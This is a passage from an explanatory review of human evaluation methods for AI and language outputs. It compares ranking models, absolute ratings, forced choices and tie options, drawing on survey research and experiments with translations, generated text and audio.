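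If every group contains every system, all systems face the same opponents, so their scores need no correction for differences in opponents. Halpern and colleagues present a theorem that fitting Bradley–Terry gives exactly the Borda order when all pairs are covered equally and each output has its own strength. This holds even if Bradley–Terry describes the raters badly. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proves a similar result for raters whose preferences differ for reasons the researchers can't see.

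The model therefore doesn't fix the reversal between A and B. Fitted to the 100 rankings, it gives strengths of about 4.7 for B, 3.5 for A and 1 for C. These strengths predict that 58% of raters prefer B to A, but only 40% do. A researcher would notice this mismatch by comparing the predicted win rates with the observed ones, but not by looking at the strengths alone.

The Plackett–Luce model extends this approach to whole rankings. The rater first picks the best output, and each output's chance of being picked is proportional to its strength. The rater then picks the next best from the remaining outputs in the same way, and so on. If A, B and C have strengths of 3, 2 and 1, the order A, B, C has a probability of 3/6 × 2/3, or one third. The model assumes Luce's choice axiom, which implies that the relative chances of picking A or B stay the same whatever the other options are. This assumption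 rules out a true reversal. *On Top-k Selection from m-wise Partial Rankings via Borda Counting* (2022) proves that if rankings follow the model, scoring them by position recovers the order of the strengths. But the 100 raters' rankings don't follow it. When fitted to them, Plackett–Luce predicts that 62% of raters prefer B to A, which is further from the truth than the Bradley–Terry estimate.

Shah and Wainwright (2015), in *Simple, Robust and Optimal Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons*, note that models of this kind often fit real comparisons poorly. They prove that counting wins, without any model, recovers the order of the average win rates about as efficiently as any method can. Their proof assumes that comparisons are independent, but the 28 pairs in one ranking of eight outputs are not. Even so, their result gives researchers with complete rankings little reason to prefer a model if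 they only need the order.

Both models give only relative strengths, because doubling every strength leaves all the predicted win rates unchanged. They also don't measure how much better one system is than another. If every rater notices that W is slightly better than X, W never loses, and the estimated ratio of their strengths is infinite. The standard Bradley–Terry model doesn't allow ties, so it suits forced-choice data. *A Bayesian Bradley-Terry model to compare multiple ML algorithms* (2022) lists several extensions that do allow them.

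Near-copies in the candidate set affect Bradley–Terry scores in the same way as they affect the Borda count. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to outputs with many close neighbours, but it depends on researchers' judgement of how to measure similarity. Counting the six versions of C as one system would reduce B's lead over A from 2.2 points to 0.2.

### What can go wrong with averages of absolute ratings

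Absolute ratings avoid some of these problems. If researchers delete C's ratings, the averages of A and B stay the same. But these averages have other weaknesses, which Ethayarajh and Jurafsky examine in *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation* using utility theory. Utility is economists' term for how much someone values an outcome.

They show that averages on a five-point scale can reverse a preference even if the rater sees all the steps as equal. Suppose the rater values each text at a precise number between 0 and 5 and rounds it up to the next whole number. System X always produces texts worth 3.9, which get a 4. Half of system Y's texts are worth 3.1 and half are worth 4.1, so they get 4s and 5s. X is better on average, by 3.9 to 3.6, but Y has the higher average rating, by 4.5 to 4.

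This can happen only if the two systems are less than a point apart, because rounding up never adds a full point. Gaps that small are common when a new system improves slightly on the last one. However, the example relies on Y's texts falling just above the whole numbers. If the quality of both systems' texts varies widely, rounding adds about the same amount to each average and most of the error cancels. A continuous scale, which Ethayarajh and Jurafsky recommend, would largely remove the problem.

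Averaging scores across people is harder to justify when they use the scale differently. Suppose a rater who uses only the scores from 40 to 60 prefers X by 5 points, and one who uses 0 to 100 prefers Y by 50. Y then leads by 22.5 points on average, although the raters are evenly split and may feel equally strongly. Ranking the two systems would give each rater the same influence, even if one cared much more than the other. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky argue that ratings are comparable if raters agree on the best and worst possible outcomes and give them the same scores. Reference translations can provide such fixed points for machine translation, but stories have no single ideal version.

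They also tested averages in practice. They asked 90 crowdworkers to read five stories from each of five sources, a human and four versions of the language model GPT-3. The crowdworkers rated the stories from 1 to 5 and also estimated the probability, from 0 to 100%, that one source was a better writer than another. The researchers expected each larger model to beat the next smaller one, the human to beat the smallest model, and the human and the largest model to be about equal.

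The probability estimates matched all five expectations, but the ratings matched only two. The average ratings put the four models in the expected order, but two of the three steps, of 0.32 and 0.24 points, were not statistically significant. The ratings also favoured the largest model over the human by 0.39 points. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky blame distorted ratings rather than a lack of statistical power, and they put the power of every test at nearly 100%. That is hard to reconcile with the two non-significant steps, because a test with that much power would almost certainly detect differences of the observed size. The expected answers are also partly assumptions, since readers may really have preferred the largest model's stories to the human ones.

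The results therefore show that people can give clearer answers when they compare whole systems directly. The results don't support forced ranking in particular, because the crowdworkers could answer 50% instead of choosing a system, and they judged the systems after reading several outputs from each. Like a win rate, the estimated probability doesn't show how much better a system is.

### Repeatable rankings and repeatable scores

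Researchers who only want a ranking can ask whether a similar study would reproduce it. Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) investigated this in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, where professional translators marked errors in machine translations of 181 documents. The study covered 15 English–German and 13 English–Chinese systems, counting a human translation in each set. Three translators assessed every output, so the researchers could simulate many smaller studies by choosing different subsets of the ratings. They then measured how often every significant difference in one simulated study had the same direction in another.

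The clearest improvement came from having the same person rate all the systems' translations of a document. For English–German, this roughly doubled the chance of a stable ranking compared with assigning translations with no such rule. If a rater is harsh or dislikes a particular style, that affects all the systems on the same text. The raters, who were translators, saw one translation at a time and could give two the same score. Studies can therefore get some of the benefit usually credited to ranking while still allowing ties, if each rater scores every system's output for the same text.

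With a fixed budget, it was also better to rate more documents once than to rate half as many twice. Standardising each translator's scores helped, mostly in studies where the work was poorly assigned. Giving translators equal shares of the work made English–German rankings more stable but English–Chinese rankings less stable. Riley and colleagues attribute this to the English–Chinese translators, who agreed less about individual documents but more about the overall order. They still recommend equal shares, combined with training and clear guidelines to reduce such noise.

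A stable ranking may still be wrong. If all raters favour longer outputs, repeated studies will produce the same ranking, but it will partly reflect length. Riley and colleagues acknowledge that reducing variation could move a ranking away from the true one. They did not study how to measure a system's absolute quality.

*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) examines the difference between reliable rankings and reliable scores. It studies tests of AI agents, which combine a language model with software that lets it use tools, but the calculation is the same if human raters take the place of that software. Suppose real differences between systems contribute 0.25 to the variance of average scores. Raters and inputs that favour particular systems contribute another 0.04, and harsh raters or difficult inputs that move all the systems together contribute 0.12. These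 shared shifts can't change the order, so the reliability of the ranking is 0.25/0.29, or 0.86. They do change the scores, so the reliability of the scores is only 0.25/0.41, or 0.61.

Hardy and colleagues found that the scores were less reliable than the rankings in all nine sets of tests they analysed this way. In several sets, the reliability of the scores stayed near zero as the number of tasks grew, while the rankings became more reliable. These were pass-or-fail tasks with automatic marking, so the difference may not be the same size in human preference studies.

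With full rankings, the two reliability figures are always equal, because no rater or input can raise or lower all the systems' scores together. A researcher could therefore calculate a very high reliability for the scores of eight systems even if all eight were poor.

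## Experiments on bunched ratings and forced distinctions

A ban on ties always produces distinctions, but their value depends on why the rater would otherwise have given equal scores. If two summaries are equally good, a forced choice adds only noise or bias. But if the rater prefers one and can't show it on the scale, or hasn't looked closely enough to notice a difference, a forced choice may reveal a real preference.

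### Why ratings bunch

Scores can cluster because the outputs are alike, because the scale has too few points, because many outputs deserve the top score, or because raters aren't trying. The scores alone rarely show which of these is the cause, but collecting two kinds of rating for the same outputs can help.

Lin, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Cottage*, studied ratings of 10,362 audio clips, many of which AI systems had generated from text descriptions. Earlier studies had collected ratings of how well each clip matched its description. Lin and colleagues had five crowdworkers rate the sound quality of each clip without seeing the description. The average ratings for matching the description clustered at the maximum of 5, while the average quality ratings centred on 3.

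The relevance question itself is a more likely cause of the bunched ratings than similar clips or a coarse scale. Once a clip contains every sound in its description, it can't match the description any better, however tinny it sounds. The clips were not all alike, since many matched their descriptions almost perfectly but sounded only average. Raters also scored relevance on a scale from 0 to 10, which Lin and colleagues converted to 1 to 5. Ranking the fully matching clips without ties would spread the scores, but raters would probably have to use something other than relevance, such as sound quality.

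Averages can also bunch when the individual ratings don't. An average close to 5 requires nearly every rater to score at or near the top, but an average of 3 can come from five raters who all chose 3 or from five who disagreed. The quality raters disagreed a lot, with an intra-class correlation of about 0.32 for a single rating, compared with about 0.44 for relevance. Averaging may therefore have hidden some disagreement in the cluster around 3.

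The top of a scale can affect answers even when people enter their own number. In an experiment for the polling company YouGov, Markovits and Liu (2024, *How do scale ceilings affect “compensation demand” survey responses?*) had people report a price with a slider. The slider's maximum affected both the spread of the answers and the share of people who chose that maximum.

Careless raters can cause bunching anywhere on the scale. Lin and colleagues hid one clip of obviously high or low quality in each batch of 11, and rejected the batch if the worker's score for that clip was off by 2 points or more. They found that workers who gave everything a middling score could usually pass this check, so they also looked for workers whose scores hardly varied, and barred those a manual review confirmed as careless. A ban on ties would stop workers from giving every clip a 3, but it would also remove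 this warning sign, because careless scores would be as widely spread as careful ones.

### Ranking and rating personal values

Survey researchers encountered bunched ratings long before anyone compared language models, because most people think honesty, good manners and responsibility are all important. Some researchers argued that only a ranking makes people reveal their priorities. The 1980 General Social Survey, a large survey of American adults, tested this with 13 qualities a child might have. About a third of the participants were randomly assigned to rate each quality from "not at all important" to "extremely important". The others picked the three most desirable qualities and the best of those three, then the three least important and the least important of all. This only partly prevented ties, since the seven qualities in the middle remained tied.

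Alwin and Krosnick (1985), in *The measurement of values in surveys*, concluded that ranking and rating put the qualities in a similar order overall but gave different pictures of how people's values differ. *The Measurement of Values for Children*, a report on the same experiment, gives figures for 655 parents who ranked the qualities and 318 who rated them. The correlation between the two average orders was 0.97. Honesty came first in both, with 66% of the ranking group placing it in their top three and 66% of the rating group calling it extremely important. The methods differed more for less popular qualities. For example, 6% of the ranking group put being a good student in their top three, but 24% of the rating group called it extremely important.

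Forcing people to choose made almost no difference to the average order of the 13 qualities. That is encouraging for preference studies that use ratings, but the qualities differed widely in popularity, and two systems of nearly equal quality could more easily change places between the two methods.

The methods disagreed much more about individuals. In the ratings, parents who valued conformity, such as obedience and good manners, also tended to value self-direction, such as curiosity and good judgement, with a correlation of 0.68. In the rankings, conformity and self-direction were opposite ends of a single scale. Parents who rate everything highly push the correlation up, while the fixed total of a ranking pushes it down, so neither result is a reliable measure of how the two values are related.

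To find out which method measured values better, the researchers tested how well parents' education, occupation, income, race and religion predicted their position between conformity and self-direction. These characteristics explained 44% of the variation in the rankings and 27% in the ratings. However, the researchers chose them because earlier studies, which had used rankings, had linked them to parents' values, so the test favoured rankings.

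Krosnick and Alwin (1988), in *A test of the form-resistant correlation hypothesis*, proposed that some people avoid hard choices by rating everything as equally desirable. A year earlier, *Satisficing* (Krosnick and Alwin, 1987) had reported that 9.8% of the 468 people in the rating group gave all 13 qualities the same rating, and 42% gave the same rating to at least nine. "Satisficing" means settling for a good-enough answer instead of working out the best one.

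The average variance of a person's 13 ratings was higher among college graduates (0.63) than among people who had not finished high school (0.32). Krosnick and Alwin interpret this as a sign that people satisfice more when a question takes them more effort. They expected parents to distinguish more carefully than people without children, because parents should have thought more about the subject, but they found no difference.

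They then removed the people who made few distinctions and recalculated the correlation between conformity and self-direction. Their statistical model already allowed for a general tendency to rate things highly, so the correlation started at −0.12 instead of the strongly positive figure for parents. It fell to −0.47 when they dropped everyone who gave eight or more qualities the same rating. This was closer to the ranking result, and they concluded in the 1988 article that ranking may be the better way to measure values.

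The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than it looks. Dropping the most obvious satisficers, who rated everything the same, left the correlation at −0.12. The correlation fell only as the researchers also dropped people who had made some distinctions, and by the end they had removed more than two-fifths of the sample. Krosnick and Alwin acknowledge that equal ratings may also reflect what people think.

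Removing people with equal ratings can also create a negative correlation by itself. Suppose everyone answers carefully and values conformity and self-direction each either a lot or a little, with all four combinations equally common. The correlation between the two values is then 0. If a researcher removes everyone who values both equally, only people who favour one over the other remain, and the correlation drops to −1.

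Maio, Roese and colleagues (1996), in *Rankings, ratings, and the measurement of values*, used a test that depended less on earlier rankings. They had the same people rank and rate 42 values, give their attitudes to 30 controversial issues, and judge 74 behaviours. They checked 36 links that should exist if the answers were valid, such as a link between valuing honesty and disapproving of dishonest behaviour. Overall, ratings predicted these attitudes and judgements better than rankings did.

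Ratings also tended to predict better than rankings among people who gave few or a moderate number of different ratings. If those people had real priorities that their equal ratings didn't show, forcing them to rank the values should have improved the predictions. The opposite result suggests that their rankings contained distinctions that meant little to them.

### Making people compare before they rate

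Researchers can ask people to compare items and still let them give equal scores. In *Improving Value Ratings*, Beatty, Martin and colleagues had some participants rank nine personal values, do unrelated tasks, and then rate the same values from 1 to 9. Others only rated them. The participants were 788 students and 421 of their parents in four countries. The researchers counted how many participants gave the same score to at least five of the nine values.

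| Country | Students: rating only | Students: ranking first | Parents: rating only | Parents: ranking first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 49.8% | 18.2% | 29.5% | 22.3% |
| France | 17.9% | 4.4% | 23.3% | 19.2% |
| Denmark | 30.4% | 12.0% | 21.6% | 18.4% |
| Germany | 45.8% | 14.1% | 15.2% | 14.5% |

Ranking the values before rating them greatly reduced the number of students with bunched ratings, although the difference in France was not statistically significant. It had no significant effect on parents in any country. Beatty and colleagues suggest that students had thought less about their values, so the ranking task helped them more. Another possibility is that parents, who filled in the questionnaire at home, read the whole list before they started rating.

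These results show that ranking can make later ratings more varied, but not that it makes them more accurate. Students may have remembered their rankings and tried to make their ratings match, although the unrelated tasks were meant to prevent this.

A quicker approach is to have people pick only their most and least important values before they rate the whole list. In two mail surveys of the general public, this reduced bunching at the top of the scale and strengthened the links between the ratings and other measures. A similar study of web pages could have raters name the best and worst page in a group, then score all of them. Raters would have to compare the pages but could still give eight good pages the same score.

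### Repeating a forced choice

Another way to test whether a forced choice reflects a preference is to ask for it again. In *Measuring Value Choices*, Jacoby (2011) did this with five political values (freedom, equality, economic security, social order and morality). Respondents to an internet survey saw every possible set of three values and chose the most and least important in each. Each pair of values appeared in three sets, so every respondent compared it three times and could never call a tie. A few weeks later, the same people ranked all five values.

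Jacoby assumes that each value has a fixed importance to a person and that every choice includes some random error. If two values matter equally, the error alone determines the choice, and the person has only a one-in-four chance of making the same choice all three times. If one value matters much more, the choice will usually be the same. The survey showed the values in random order, so a person who habitually clicked on the first one would look inconsistent rather than sure of their preference.

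Jacoby analysed the answers of 812 people and concluded that people do put these values in order and that a single ranking represents their choices quite accurately. Forced choices can therefore carry a lot of information when the items are as different as freedom and morality. They may carry less when the items are competent summaries of the same article. The analysis also left out the 188 people in the sample who didn't complete all ten sets, and they may have found the choices harder.

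Forcing people to answer can create patterns that disappear when they can say they have no opinion. Krosnick and Alwin describe an earlier experiment by Schuman and Presser, who asked whether Russian leaders really wanted to get along with the United States and whether Arab nations really wanted peace with Israel. When the questions did not mention that people might have no opinion, answers to the two were very strongly related. When the researchers asked people whether they had an opinion and removed those who said no, the relation fell to zero.

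It isn't certain which result is right. Krosnick and Alwin point out that people can save effort either by giving an opinion they don't have or by saying they have no opinion. A tie option creates the same dilemma, because offering it may lose weak but real preferences, while leaving it out makes people with no preference choose anyway.

### The same responses rated and compared

Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, tested both formats on the kind of text that preference studies usually evaluate. They used 500 pairs of responses to the same instructions, all written by Alpaca-7B, a small language model. Thirteen crowdworkers rated single responses from 1 to 7. Another 13 saw the responses in pairs and either picked the better one or answered "Equally Good/Bad", an option they were instructed on screen to use sparingly. Four workers judged each item.

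The researchers combined the answers of three of the four workers and converted the ratings into choices by counting the higher-rated response as the winner and equal ratings as a tie. They report that ratings and comparisons disagreed in about 60% of pairs, a figure that includes several kinds of disagreement.

| Ratings | Comparisons | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Tie | Tie | 13.3% |
| Winner | Same winner | 27.3% |
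| Tie | Winner | 27.5% |
| Winner | Tie | 17.5% |
| Winner | Opposite winner | 14.2% |

In about three-quarters of the disagreements, one format produced a tie and the other a winner. The two formats produced opposite winners in only 14.2% of all pairs, so they contradicted each other less often than the headline figure suggests. Their agreement was still modest. When both produced a winner, it was the same one 66% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

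Equal ratings barely predicted whether people would call two responses equal when comparing them side by side. The comparisons tied in 33% of pairs with tied ratings and in 30% of pairs where one response was rated higher.

One reason may be the way the researchers combined the ratings. Elsewhere in the paper, they averaged three people's ratings and rounded the result to a whole number. If they did the same here, responses with averages of 4.67 and 5.33 would both have become 5s, creating a tie that wasn't in the individual ratings. High ratings also left little room for differences. About 80% of the responses scored above 4, and people often gave the maximum of 7.

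The responses in each pair came from the same model, so many of them may have been similar. Bansal and colleagues found some support for this. Among pairs where one response was rated higher, the average gap was 1.58 points when the comparison had the same winner, 1.28 when it had the opposite winner, and 1.29 when it was a tie. The people comparing responses also split their votes more evenly on pairs where the ratings and comparisons disagreed. Similarity explains only part of the disagreement, though, because a gap of 1.28 points on a seven-point scale isn't negligible.

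### Different formats or different people?

Different people rated and compared the responses, so some of the disagreement would have occurred even if both groups had used the same format. Bansal and colleagues measured agreement within the comparison format by checking the combined answer of three workers against the answer of a fourth. Agreement was 62.7%, but they gave half credit when only one side called a tie, which they did not do when calculating the 60% disagreement between formats.

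With the same half credit, ratings and comparisons agreed 63.1% of the time. By this measure, changing the format produced no more disagreement than asking another person. This test isn't quite fair, because each format combined three people's answers, which should be less noisy than one person's. If the format had no effect, the two formats should have agreed more than 62.7% of the time, so some of the disagreement may still come from the format.

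Results from language models also suggest that differences between people aren't the whole explanation, because the same model could reach different results in the two formats. GPT-3.5 judged about 42,000 pairs in both formats, and its ratings and comparisons disagreed in 58% of them. Its comparisons were ties for 48% of the pairs with tied ratings and 46% of the others, so, as with people, a tie in one format hardly predicted a tie in the other. GPT-4's ratings and comparisons disagreed in 50% of a smaller sample. These are old models, and their judgements don't show how people think.

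In another test, workers saw both responses together but rated each from 1 to 7 instead of picking a winner. Their ratings implied a different result from the separate ratings in 58% of 500 pairs, so using the same scale did little to improve agreement. Seeing the responses together may have changed how people scored them, although a second round of separate ratings would also have differed somewhat from the first.

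Some workers' explanations give an idea of how the formats may lead people to notice different things. One instruction asked for a fill-in-the-blank question that followed a long list of rules, but neither response contained a blank. The people rating the responses separately gave the first a 4 and the second a 2, mostly because the second broke more rules. Two of the three people comparing them preferred the second, one because it made more sense and one because the first was "kind of boring in comparison".

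Such examples are hard to generalise from. The paper's abstract says that people give higher ratings to dense responses and prefer accuracy when they compare responses. In this example, though, the denser response got the lower rating and won the comparison, which was decided by a single vote.

Because workers could call a tie, the experiment doesn't show what they would have chosen if they had to pick a winner in every pair, but we can calculate two possible outcomes from its figures. If the workers had broken their ties at random, they would have matched the ratings in 61% of the pairs where the ratings had a winner. This would have risen to 76% if they had always broken ties in favour of the higher-rated response. Researchers could test what workers actually do by offering the "equal" option to some and withholding it from others. If the workers without the option matched the ratings in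 clearly more than 61% of these pairs, that would mean their choices contained some of the same information as the ratings.

### How the format changed the winner

Bansal and colleagues also tested whether the choice of format affects comparisons between systems. They trained two reward models, programs that predict how highly a judge would score a response. One was trained on GPT-3.5's ratings and the other on its comparisons. Alpaca-7B wrote 64 responses to each of 553 new instructions, and each reward model picked the one it scored highest. The researchers compared these two improved versions of Alpaca-7B with the original by measuring how often each beat DaVinci-003, an older OpenAI model.

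When people compared responses side by side, the version trained on comparisons won 45.1% of the time, clearly ahead of the version trained on ratings at 39.2% and the original system at 33.9%. When people rated the responses separately, the version trained on ratings was slightly ahead, improving on the original by 5.0 percentage points, while the version trained on comparisons improved on it by 4.3.

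With 553 instructions and one judgement for each, the standard error of a difference between two win rates is up to 3 points. The 5.9-point lead in the comparisons is about twice that, but the 0.7-point lead in the ratings could easily be chance. The human results look more like a difference that appeared in only one format than a true reversal.

The reversal was clearer when GPT-3.5 was the judge and the researchers used a different type of reward model. In ratings, the version trained on ratings won by 47.7% to 42.0%. In comparisons, the version trained on comparisons won by 47.3% to 43.9%. One version had learned by predicting scores and the other by predicting winners. To rule out this difference as the cause, the researchers converted the ratings into winners and trained both versions the same way. Each version still did better in the format it had learned from.

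This pattern is the best evidence in the paper that the formats measure partly different preferences. If ratings and comparisons were two noisy measures of the same thing, the better version would tend to win in both. However, GPT-3.5 also supplied the training data, so each version had been trained to produce outputs that GPT-3.5 favored in one format. The effect may be smaller when people judge systems not trained on either format.

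### When more than one answer fits

Forced choices can also hide that a rater found several answers reasonable. Guerdan and colleagues model this for labelling tasks, such as deciding whether a comment is toxic. They separate three reasons people give different labels. People may understand the comment differently, make mistakes, or find both answers reasonable and differ in which one they pick.

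For each comment, let θ be the shares of people whose considered answer is "yes", "no" or "both". A table of probabilities E describes mistakes, such as overlooking one of the reasonable answers. A second table F describes which single answer people give when they would have ticked both. The shares of forced answers are then

O = F(Eθ).

Suppose raters make no mistakes, and 40% think a comment is toxic, 35% think it isn't, and 25% think both answers are reasonable. If everyone in the last group answers "yes" when forced to choose, 65% of all answers are "yes". If they all answer "no", only 40% are. A rule that removes comments when at least half of raters call them toxic would remove the comment in the first case and keep it in the second, although the raters' opinions are the same.

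Researchers can't tell from the forced answers alone which case applies, because a result of 65% could also mean that 65% of people firmly think the comment is toxic and nobody is torn. To work backwards to people's opinions, they need to know how often someone who answered "yes" would also have accepted "no", which they could find out by letting some raters tick every reasonable answer. The model also relies on the assumption that everyone who is torn over a particular comment is equally likely to choose "yes", which would be wrong if some people are more cautious than others.

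Guerdan and colleagues show that this can affect which automated judge researchers choose. They had five commercial language models label the toxicity of comments. They then evaluated these judges with the usual method, which compares their labels to forced human labels, and with methods that allow for several reasonable answers. The judge selected by the usual method performed up to 34% worse than the one selected by their alternative. A model can match people's forced answers well and still disagree with them about which comments are ambiguous.

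Guerdan and colleagues note that a "maybe" option on a yes-or-no question can capture the missing information if raters are told to use it whenever both answers are reasonable. A tie option can do something similar in comparisons of two outputs, but its meaning depends on the instructions and on how researchers record ties. In the study by Bansal and colleagues, crowdworkers had to choose "equal" themselves, and the screen discouraged that choice. For GPT-3.5, the researchers recorded a tie whenever its preference changed after they swapped the order of the two responses. Such a tie may show only that the order affected its preference.

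People may deliberately call a tie for two different reasons. Jacoby distinguishes indifference, where people don't care about the difference between two options, from ambivalence, where they feel pulled both ways. A rater might call two web pages equal because they look almost the same, or because one has a better layout and the other has more accurate text. In the first case, forcing a choice would reveal little about the pages' quality. In the second, it might show whether the rater cares more about layout or accuracy, but separate ratings for layout and accuracy would show this more directly and still let the rater call the pages equal overall.

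## Experiments comparing relative judgements with independent ratings

Bansal and colleagues found that ratings and comparisons of the same two outputs can conflict, but a conflict doesn't show which format is better. To judge that, researchers usually test whether raters agree more when using one format and whether it separates more of the systems from each other. In most of these experiments, raters who compared outputs could call them equal, so better results for comparison are not evidence for banning ties.

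### More judgements or better ones

Belz and Kow (2010), in *Comparing Rating Scales and Preference Judgements in Language Evaluation*, ran three pairs of experiments on computer-written text. The texts were wind forecasts for offshore oil rigs, short phrases such as "the small blue fan" that pick out one picture from a set of seven, and introductions to Wikipedia articles in which programs had chosen how to refer to each person. In one experiment of each pair, evaluators rated a single text at a time. In the other, different evaluators saw two texts and moved a slider towards the better one, further for a stronger preference. They could declare a tie by leaving the slider in the middle and ticking a box to confirm it.

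In the table, the first number in each cell is for ratings and the second is for comparisons.

| Texts | Quality | Judgements | Pairs of systems with a significant difference | Kendall's W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | Clarity | 300 / 300 | 19 / 26 of 45 | 0.54 / 0.72 |
| Wikipedia | Fluency | 300 / 300 | 27 / 24 of 45 | 0.76 / 0.73 |
| Forecasts | Clarity | 484 / 1,210 | 24 / 34 of 55 | 0.50 / 0.63 |
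| Forecasts | Fluency | 484 / 1,210 | 23 / 32 of 55 | 0.53 / 0.54 |
| Descriptions | Clarity | 896 / 3,136 | 7 / 19 of 28 | 0.47 / 0.57 |
| Descriptions | Fluency | 896 / 3,136 | 15 / 22 of 28 | 0.68 / 0.65 |

Comparison separated more systems than rating did in five of the six rows, but four of those rows come from experiments with far more comparisons than ratings, and each comparison involves two systems. Each forecasting system received 44 ratings but took part in 220 comparisons, and each describing system received 112 ratings but took part in 784 comparisons. More data alone makes more differences significant. The extra data may also have raised Kendall's W for the forecasts, since each evaluator saw a system's work twice when rating and ten times when comparing. The forecast evaluators also came from different populations, with university staff giving the ratings and students making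 the comparisons.

Belz and Kow argue that differences between systems account for more of the variation in scores when evaluators compare texts than when they rate them. They cite the F ratio, which compares the variation between systems with the variation within each system's scores. The F ratio grows with the amount of data, but it is easy to convert into a share of the total variation, which does not grow in this way. Systems explained about 5% of the variation in the clarity of the descriptions in both formats. For the clarity of the forecasts, they explained 33% of the variation in ratings and 19% in comparisons. These shares somewhat understate the effect of systems in the comparisons, because a system's score in each comparison also depended on its opponent. Even so, it isn't clear that comparison would have done better than rating on the forecasts and descriptions with equal amounts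 of data.

The Wikipedia experiment is the fairest test, because it had 300 judgements in each format and every comparison was between a system's text and the human original. Comparison worked much better for clarity. Differences between systems accounted for 48% of the variation, up from 25% with ratings, and evaluators repeated their own judgements more consistently. For fluency, ratings did slightly better on all of these measures. Belz and Kow conclude that evaluators found clarity hard to judge in isolation. A researcher using only ratings would have thought that the systems differed less in clarity than in fluency.

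The interface may explain part of the improvement. Evaluators who compared texts saw references that differed from the original in orange and identical ones in yellow, while evaluators who rated texts saw all references in yellow. The orange showed evaluators where to look, and the original showed them who an unclear "he" referred to. This would help them judge clarity more than fluency.

Comparison helped in a different way in the description experiment, by removing differences in how evaluators used the rating slider. The slider had no numbers, and differences between evaluators explained as much of the variation in fluency scores as differences between systems did. The evaluator differences almost vanished in the comparisons, since an evaluator choosing between two texts cannot mark both down. But the evaluators who gave ratings agreed on the order of the systems about as well as those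 who made comparisons, so comparison did not resolve a disagreement about the descriptions.

### What a continuous scale contributes

Studies that replace a short rating scale with comparison often change the scale at the same time. In *RankME*, Novikova, Dušek and Rieser (2018) used an intermediate format that helps separate the two changes. They took the first 100 outputs from each of three systems that turn structured data into sentences, and three crowdworkers judged each output.

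In the first format, crowdworkers rated each sentence on a six-point scale. In the second, called magnitude estimation, they scored each sentence against a reference sentence with a fixed score, so a sentence that seemed twice as good got double the score. In the third, RankME, they used the same open-ended scale but scored the sentences from all the systems relative to each other.

Novikova and colleagues also had some crowdworkers judge naturalness, informativeness and overall quality in a single task, and others judge each in a separate task. The table gives the intra-class correlation, where higher values mean more agreement.

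| Questions | Quality judged | Six-point rating | Magnitude estimation | RankME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | Overall quality | 0.41 | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| Separate | Naturalness | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.42 |
| Separate | Informativeness | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| Together | Overall quality | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| Together | Naturalness | 0.07 | −0.03 | 0.11 |
| Together | Informativeness | 0.93 | 0.59 | 0.72 |

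With separate questions, agreement on overall quality was 0.27 higher with RankME than with the six-point scale. The first step, from the six-point scale to magnitude estimation, produced 0.19 of this gain. Raters scored the systems' outputs against each other only in the second step, from magnitude estimation to RankME, so comparison between systems can account for only the remaining 0.08. For naturalness, each step added 0.15. The gain from the first step isn't purely the effect of a continuous scale, because magnitude estimation already involves a comparison with the reference sentence.

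The advantage was much less consistent when raters answered all three questions together. In that setup, agreement on overall quality was lower with RankME than with ordinary magnitude estimation, and the six-point scale gave the best agreement on informativeness. Asking about overall quality separately raised agreement on the six-point scale from 0.02 to 0.41, more than any change of format did. Raters who answered everything at once tended to give similar scores for naturalness and overall quality, but the two were almost unrelated when raters judged them separately.

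RankME was the only format that clearly ordered the three systems by overall quality. But it ordered them less clearly than magnitude estimation did for informativeness, and no format clearly separated them by naturalness. These results are weak evidence about which format separates systems best, because three systems give only three pairs to compare. They are not evidence for forced choice, because Novikova and colleagues let raters give systems the same score and later converted the scores into wins, losses and ties.

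### Seeing translations side by side

Translators can also look for errors in one output at a time or in several at once. In *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, Song, Riley and colleagues (2025) had professional translators evaluate news translations from Chinese into English and from English into German. For each language pair, the researchers chose five pairs of systems that scored similarly on an automatic measure of quality.

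The translators used three formats. In the first, they saw one translation and marked each error with its type and severity. A major error usually carried a penalty of 5 points and a minor one 1 point. In the second, they marked errors in the same way but saw two translations side by side. In the third, they saw two translations and only said which was better, on a five-point scale with "much better" at each end and "about the same" in the middle. They could tie two translations by choosing the middle option or, when marking errors, by giving both the same total.

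The same three translators judged each text in all three formats, so this comparison is better controlled than those that used different groups of people. Song and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for full agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level.

| Measure | Errors, one translation | Errors, two translations | Preference only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement, Chinese–English | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
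| Agreement, English–German | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Ties, Chinese–English | 7% | 17% | 19% |
| Ties, English–German | 7% | 12% | 16% |
| System pairs with a significant difference (p < 0.05) | 6 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

Asking only for a preference barely improved agreement. Marking errors side by side, which combines comparison with a detailed task, improved it more, at least for English–German. Song and colleagues suggest that translators who give only a preference have to weigh accuracy, style and other qualities in their heads. In line with this, these translators' agreement on German translations was 0.31 for the shortest third of the texts and 0.16 for the longest third.

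Translators found more ties when they saw both translations side by side. When they worked on one translation at a time, they often marked an error in one and missed the same error in the other. They marked shared errors consistently in only 27% of cases for Chinese–English and 45% for English–German, compared with 68% and 79% when they worked side by side. Many of the differences in the separate judgements were therefore probably oversights. A rule against ties would have made translators choose a winner even when comparing the translations had shown them that the two were equally good.

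Practice may account for some of the improvement. The translators marked single translations in 2023 and did the side-by-side work in 2024, with other projects in between. They also became more consistent across translations that never appeared on the same screen, from 27% to 47% for Chinese–English and from 46% to 64% for English–German. Song and colleagues suggest that comparing translations had given the translators clearer standards for what counts as an error.

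All three formats put the two systems in the same order for nine of the ten pairs. In the remaining pair, both forms of error marking found one German system significantly better, while the preferences slightly favoured the other, but not significantly. Song and colleagues attribute this to ties, which made up 37% of the preferences for that pair, and warn that a simple preference may miss subtle differences. In their significance tests, however, preferences found a significant difference between the systems in more pairs than either form of error marking did. Preferences also cost about a third less to collect than error marks on single translations.

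### Comparing outputs and still rating them

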